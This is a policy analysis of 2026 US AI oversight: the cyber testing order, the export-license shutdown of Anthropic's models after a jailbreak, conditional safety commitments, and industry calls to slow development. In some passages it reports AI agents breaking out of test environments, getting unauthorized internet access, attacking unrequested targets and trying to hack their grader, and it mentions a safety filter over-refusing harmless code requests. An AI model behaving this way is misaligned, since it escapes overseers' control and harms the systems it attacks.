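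But the leaked draft already made the review voluntary, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A voluntary review can slow a company down only if the company feels unable to refuse, so Trump's objection makes most sense if he expected developers to treat the review as mandatory.

### Executive Order 14409

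Trump signed a revised order on June 2 without a ceremony. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
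3. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public could wait much longer. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

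Sacks won most of what he wanted. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that he had secured the 30-day window, limited the framework to advanced models, and kept it voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House repeated the point on social media, writing, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

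The clause has less effect than it seems to. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not have created a licensing system by this order, because he cited no statute that would allow one. The clause also covers only its own section of the order, so it does not stop a department from using powers that Congress has given it in other laws.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was broadly right, but worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

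Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams wrote in the CSIS analysis that the order would change little. Apart from the shorter window, it was largely the same as the May draft. The main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. They concluded that people who wanted faster AI development still had the upper hand in the White House. This was a fair reading of the order's text, but it did not account for the Commerce Department's next actions.

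### The export license letter

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against hacking, went to the public.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. An official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg the next day, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China,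 Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

#### The evidence of danger

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing, who had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the result as a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, an older and much weaker Claude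 model.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government's later actions are consistent with the results. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

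The government's best argument is that on June 12 it could not yet know how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials had heard that someone could get around the safeguards on the model with the strongest hacking skills on the market. Checking whether the jailbreak exposed those skills would take days, and an attack on a bank or a power grid might take less. A temporary stop is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

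Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "halt all new model deployments". The company had also taken part in the kind of review that Trump's order encourages. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, cooperating did not protect Anthropic three days later.

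#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. He cited a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services and a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies. The department had apparently never used that law in this way.

Lawyers doubted that either one fit. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for the worry about foreign spies, given the models' reported abilities. But the rule covers a specific set of countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against all foreigners.

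A more basic question is whether the use of a model counts as an export at all. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government might answer that a rival can copy a model's skills by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. But for ordinary software, the export rules let a company show a foreign employee in the United States a program in the form a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct some of the original code from it.

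The administration had also given up an obvious alternative, a Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of model weights. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, saying that it stifled innovation.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. The lawsuit may therefore end without a ruling on whether the letter was legal.

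### Licensing in practice

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the government's disclaimer of preclearance four weeks earlier. Alongside the redeployment, and possibly in return for it, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for their research.

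On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it identified them to the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to a news report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

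That think tank leans left, and its vice president for technology policy, Adam Conner, argued that the framework was voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could draw its own conclusions. He thought the letter itself might have been legitimate, but feared what a president could do with an unwritten power over releases, such as favoring a company in which his family had invested. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, agreed that this was licensing and made the more practical complaint that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it.

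Strictly, a license is legal permission that a company needs before it can sell. Anthropic needed one for its foreign users, and for 18 days this had the same effect as a ban. OpenAI received only a request, and no one has shown what would have happened if it had refused. Two models in one summer are a small sample. But both leading developers changed their launch plans to suit the government, and neither could point to a published rule explaining why. "Licensing" is a fair description of how this worked for them, though Conner overstated when he wrote that the letter contradicted Trump's order, because the order ruled out licensing under its own terms and Lutnick relied on a different law.

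The restrictions on OpenAI also weaken the suspicion that the Fable letter was just another attack on Anthropic. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to hold back a model. But the administration treated Anthropic more harshly, threatening it with prosecution while politely asking OpenAI to comply.

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

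CAISI also stopped publishing reports on models that summer, possibly because of the shift to classified testing or the center's repeated changes of leadership. Outsiders lost a source of independent test results just as the results began to affect what companies could release.

The administration has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills worry the government most. But this does not justify hiding the procedure, because the administration could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal without revealing anything about cyberattacks.

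### The order and Biden's reporting duty

Goldman and others described the plans as a return to policies Trump had repealed. The resemblance is real but partial.

| | Biden's section 4.2 (2023–2025) | Trump's Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 with mainly biological data | Cyber ability above a threshold the NSA director sets |
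| Duty | Report training plans, protection of weights and results of the company's own red-team tests | None; the developer may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Secrecy | Public trigger; reports went to the government | Classified benchmark; unpublished framework |

Biden's rule was formally stronger because companies had to obey it, but it only required them to hand over the results of tests they had designed and run themselves. Under Trump's order, officials can get the model and test it themselves, which tells them much more. Neither president claimed the power to block a release in these texts, and only Trump's administration later blocked one by other means.

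Trump's trigger is also better in one respect, because a direct test of ability can catch a dangerous model trained too efficiently to cross Biden's compute threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called the benchmark a sturdier foundation than Biden's and said Congress could build a mandatory system on it. The benchmark's weakness is that officials can measure an unreleased model only if the developer brings it to them, whereas developers could tell from Biden's published threshold whether they had to report.

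The two orders also cover different risks. Biden sought information about biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, while Trump's benchmark measures only cyber ability.

### Why the administration changed course

One possible explanation is that officials dropped their ideological objection to testing after seeing what Mythos could do. Much of the timeline fits this explanation. The bank meeting, Hassett's remarks and the draft order all came within seven weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and Hassett named Mythos as the reason.

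Some of the testing predated Mythos. One of Axios' sources said that the Pentagon plan was being developed before the model appeared. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by early May, and an office of its size could hardly have done them all in four weeks. The administration had never abandoned testing at CAISI, but in 2026 the White House took an interest in it and tried to connect it to the release of models. The administration's older priorities still outweighed the evidence from Mythos, because Trump canceled the May order for fear of losing ground to China six weeks after the model was widely reported.

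The other explanation is that testing became acceptable once officials called it national security. The word "safety" does not appear in Trump's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted the same shift from safety under Biden to security. It is also suggestive that Hassett's version, which required companies to prove a model "safe", was not adopted, while a version about cyber defense was. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI. However, Hassett's version was also much stricter, so the name may not have been why it failed.

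The dates also fit this explanation poorly. Lutnick removed "safety" from the center's name and added national security to its mission in June 2025. If that change had been enough, the White House could have started reviewing releases that summer, but it waited ten months, until a model frightened the banks.

Biological weapons were on CAISI's list of national security risks from June 2025, and Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against them a month earlier, but no comparable order followed. The reason may be the kind of evidence available. Anthropic concedes that its biological tests cannot show that the risk is high, whereas a software company can check a reported flaw in an afternoon and then has to fix it. Mythos probably had its effect because it involved a subject the administration already considered its responsibility and provided proof that skeptical officials and bankers could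 verify for themselves.

This also helps explain why the order is so narrow. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to learn about it.

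## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Trump's testing order left developers to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. Critics say that a company that holds one back loses ground to rivals that carry on, and developers now make the same argument about their own promises. Some now make conditional commitments, which are safety promises that loosen or tighten depending on what rivals do.

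The idea predates the present dispute. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The newer clauses, by contrast, can let a developer speed up in response to a careless rival's progress.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at this level. A model reaches the "Critical" level when it opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI promised to "halt further development"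 in that case until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

The exception applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk for everyone, so its own precautions can prevent less of the harm.

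Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought a response from Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI. OpenAI had anticipated the objection and wrote that the rule requiring a developer to keep its safeguards above its rival's was there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The rule is weaker than it looks, because if three developers adopt the clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, each of the three may lower its safeguards to just above the fourth's. The test of overall risk should prevent this, but each company applies it to its own change, and the added risk will look small beside the risk already on the market.

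A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. Under the framework, the company's safety advisers are to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A dangerous model released elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI's own release look acceptable in an ordinary review, and the company would not have to invoke the exception.

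OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers daily practice. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their test environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work.

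None of the procedures that EconoTimes lists depends on what rivals do. They are also stricter about research than the 2025 framework, which reserved its firmest research rules for models at the Critical level. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". But the company called full safety cases an aspiration, and in May it had described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The 2025 exception presumably still applies, though OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August and could drop it.

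### Anthropic's reversal of the default

Anthropic summarized its pre-2026 policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

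For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends much stronger protections across the industry than it plans to adopt itself. If a model could help an expert team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that the model would not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that can withstand most operations by the best state-backed hackers. For its own model of this kind, Anthropic plans to extend its existing third-level protections to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments.

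Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions before continuing. The policy does not promise a delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most.

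Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral promises did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. It also complained that the old policy's fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

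In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred an open retreat to a promise Anthropic would quietly break later. Williams and Freund also saw some value in a company being honest about its constraints.

Anthropic somewhat exaggerated the change. It described the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but a footnote in that policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception was similar to OpenAI's.

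The 2026 revision reversed the default. Under the old footnote, as under OpenAI's clause, the developer keeps its precautions until a rival is shown to be careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic's strictest precautions become binding only once there is strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. The company admitted that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are. It loosened the promise in anticipation of a situation that it feared but admitted "has not yet arisen".

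In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Because this describes an intention, outsiders could not show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Google's abandoned ban

Google dropped a promise altogether. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company then published principles that ruled out some applications of AI, including weapons meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

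On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Its new principles promise human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In a blog post, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

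Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned Google's decision. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. The critics underrated one part of Google's argument. A democracy's armed forces will use AI whether or not Google sells it to them, and they may get a worse product without it. That is a reason to sell to some governments for some purposes, but it does not explain why the company had to give up its ban on surveillance that breaks international norms.

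Google mentions competition only in its explanation of the new principles, so the principles are not a conditional commitment. Even if every rival renounced autonomous weapons, the principles would not require Google to restore its old ban.

| Text | Main promise | Effect of a careless rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Safeguards before release at the High level; a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its safeguards, but must announce it and stay above the rival |
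| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic could lower its safeguards, but had to acknowledge the risk and seek regulation |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | A company plan that applies regardless; stricter measures if Anthropic leads clearly or all close rivals are careful | In a close race, the stricter measures are optional |
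| Google's principles since February 2025 | Oversight and respect for international law | None; the ban on weapons and surveillance is gone either way |

### The race argument in numbers

An invented example shows why verification matters. Developers A and B have equally good models with the same dangerous fault. Each can wait three months to fix it or release now. The numbers are each company's overall gain.

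| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A does better by releasing (4 instead of 3). If B releases, A still does better by releasing (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both release and get 1, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

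Now suppose B promises to wait unless it finds that A is about to release, in which case B will release too. If B is certain to find out in time, A gets 3 by waiting and 1 by releasing, so it waits. If B cannot find out, the promise changes nothing, because A can pretend to wait, release first and get 4.

Between these extremes, let *q* be the chance that B catches A in time. Cheating gives A an average of 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 only if *q* is more than one-third. False alarms raise this threshold. If B wrongly concludes with probability *f* that an honest A is cheating, waiting gives A an average of only 3(1 − *f*), and *q* must exceed *f* by more than one-third to deter cheating. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a 30 percent chance of a false alarm, A would get 2.5 by cheating and 2.1 by waiting, so it would cheat.

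A must be able to check B as well. Otherwise B can release without fear of a response, and A, expecting this, will release first.

Developers can easily see a rival's public launch, but it is much harder to tell whether the rival is secretly training a stronger model during a supposed pause, or whether its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes one way to check, in which staff from four outside organizations examine the company's models and safeguards on site. Such assessors could help rivals trust each other if the assessors publish enough and every important developer admits them. OpenAI's proposal that month for shared limits on AI was meant partly to keep cautious developers from falling behind, but it named nobody to check compliance, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI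 can get*.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build a powerful AI and finds that the danger can grow as the teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions to catch up. Developers therefore need to see one another's safeguards more than one another's test scores.

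The example's result also depends on its payoffs. Releasing beats waiting by 1 in each column. If an unsafe release cost the company more than 1 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, each developer would wait whatever the other did, and neither would need a conditional promise. How much restraint requires cooperation therefore depends on how the cost of safety compares with the cost of carelessness.

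### When the clause is an excuse

OpenAI's clause supports restraint better than Anthropic's current policy does, because it requires evidence of a rival's actual conduct and a public announcement. However, the clause gives rivals little incentive to be careful, because OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if others are careless but does not promise to tighten them if others are careful. Anthropic does promise this in the two cases where it will delay. If its rivals could prove they were careful, Anthropic's policy would restrict it more than OpenAI's framework restricts OpenAI.

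A clause that makes safety promises depend on rivals becomes an excuse when one careless developer anywhere can release all the others from their promises. Anthropic's stricter measures depend on "all competitors" near the frontier cooperating, so one uncooperative company in the United States or China is enough to release Anthropic from them. The condition becomes less likely to hold as more developers reach the frontier.

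The clauses also apply the same reasoning to malicious users and misaligned models. If a terrorist can already get weapons advice from a rival's unprotected model, a second model's refusal prevents little harm, so the argument for loosening safeguards is sound. That argument fails when the danger is the model's own behavior. If OpenAI's agents break out of a test environment and attack another company, the chance that a rival's agents might do the same doesn't reduce the damage. OpenAI distinguishes between these dangers when it chooses safeguards, but its exception for careless rivals covers both.

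### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 tested the race argument. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company announced the first pause on August 18, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's monitors then detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior.

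With the August pause, OpenAI partly kept a promise. It had already assessed that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and the 2025 framework called for a halt at that level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI stopped only some of its training, which is less than "halt further development" suggests. For the September pause, the company said it would not resume until it was confident in its own additional safeguards. It did not ask anyone else to pause as well.

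OpenAI later wrote, as quoted by Constantin, that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", but the phrase does not quantify the loss. The two pauses totaled about 25 days and stopped only part of the company's work. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's best model was about four months ahead of OpenAI's in cyber ability. Losing most of a month matters in a race that close, but it would not usually decide the outcome. GPT-6.1 Astra's delay also had a natural limit, because OpenAI had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready within about seven weeks.

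Lost sales are even harder to estimate. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan around the same time because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity. If OpenAI could move chips from paused training to paying users, the pause might even have recovered some revenue. Delaying a model can also reduce sales months later, so the full effect would not yet have appeared by December.

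Sam Altman accepted that the shift toward safety would have downsides but said it was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's speed. An executive has reasons to mention the downsides of a pause, since making a sacrifice looks more responsible than fixing a problem. Some of the work at OpenAI was to fix a flaw in its own security.

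Companies also risked legal action for carelessness. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped their testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards, EconoTimes reported. A large enough penalty would deter a company from an unsafe release even if it expected its rivals to go ahead.

### The safety tax

Researchers call the performance a model loses to safety measures an "alignment tax" or "safety tax." The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

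Filtering lowered the model's score only slightly, but it gave little protection, because the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The lost points are weak evidence about sales, since most customers, apart from some security firms, do not buy a model to break into computers. Moonshot's decision still matters to the race argument because a Chinese developer gave up some capability for safety, which critics of American restraint often assume none will do.

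Other studies suggest that the tax depends heavily on the method:

- Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, found that training a model on people's preferences lowered its scores on some standard language tests. Mixing in some of the original training recovered most of the loss. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an untreated one more than 100 times its size.
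- Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Its accuracy on reasoning problems fell by about 7 points with one set of training examples and about 30 with another, which taught it to refuse without thinking first.
- Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, much as Moonshot did with hacking. They found no loss in unrelated abilities, and the model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material.

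Safeguards around a finished model have drawbacks for as long as they run. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tested the kind of filter that the company's policy now promises to maintain. The filter added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of answering requests and raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. These drawbacks are noticeable but not ruinous, and engineers can reduce them. They can also get worse, as they did when the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 refused more harmless programming requests.

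These figures are evidence against the claim that all safety work is a serious handicap. Cleaner training data and preference training were a small burden or even improved the product. The filter increased the computation needed to answer requests by almost a quarter, but it caused few extra refusals. A long pause would be a much bigger handicap, though nobody has measured one. The race argument is therefore strongest for the promises that Anthropic made conditional, and it is a weak reason to drop ordinary safeguards.

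### Whether buyers pay for safety

There is little direct evidence on whether customers reward careful developers. In 2024 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 business technology buyers in the United States. Asked why they switched AI models, 46 percent cited security and safety, slightly more than cited price or performance. But the survey grouped security with safety, and a company worried about leaks of its own data may not care whether a model can help someone else make a weapon.

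Buyers also cannot easily tell which model is safer. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when customers can't judge quality, sellers struggle to charge more for good products and have less reason to offer them. Labels can help. In a 2020 experiment with connected household devices, Shane Johnson and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose products with a security label and would pay more for them. AI models have no comparable label that ordinary customers would recognize.

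Even a good label would probably help most with dangers to the buyer, such as leaks or unauthorized actions by an agent. A safeguard against biological weapons protects strangers, so a customer who pays extra for it gets almost none of the benefit. Markets usually provide too little of such protection unless a law requires it or makes the seller pay for the damage.

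## The 2026 call to slow down and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four rival AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. Within a week, customers sued the companies for illegal collusion. On September 29, two of the four leaders signed a White House safety agreement that did not limit the pace of development.

### What the executives endorsed

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

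In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

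He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

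His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

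Only the last two steps could slow the whole industry, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination under the second were "legally challenging".

His rivals answered the same day, in posts much shorter than his essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted Sam Altman and Elon Musk. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis agreed too.

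| Executive | What he endorsed | What he promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Access for outside evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (often still called xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The need for a slower pace | Nothing specific reported |

These statements show that the four agreed on a direction, but do not show agreement on a speed, a date or a way to enforce either. Musk also had a business relationship with Amodei, since Anthropic rents a lot of data center capacity from him. That may have made him friendlier, but a supplier of data center capacity would normally want its customer to train more models.

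Anthropic also wanted a law. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for government power to block unsafe ones. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks's best-known objection predates the September call. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted Trump's voluntary testing order made mandatory and the government given legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios expected new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner then published an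 opinion piece, *Anthropic Armageddon*, which argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how the argument grew louder in August. The investor Gavin Baker claimed on Sacks's podcast that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "complete and utter nonsense". When Amodei defended his views on regulation in a long post, Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that issue American driver's licenses and are notorious for their lines.

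Sacks expected models to wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not accept the same constraints, caught up. He repeated his 2025 charge that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet, and he thought start-ups and open models would disappear under those rules. He summed up the disagreement by writing that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he considered it "too powerful to centralize".

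The worry about queues is reasonable. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between generations of models was now "measured in weeks". If a regulator took two months to review each model, a company might have a better one ready before it could sell the first. But an agency that tested only the few strongest models would have a short queue, and Congress could set a deadline for the agency's decisions.

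Amodei had already addressed the charge of regulatory capture in the post that Sacks was answering. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is expensive. He argued that open models only partly solve this, since people still need computing power to run them.

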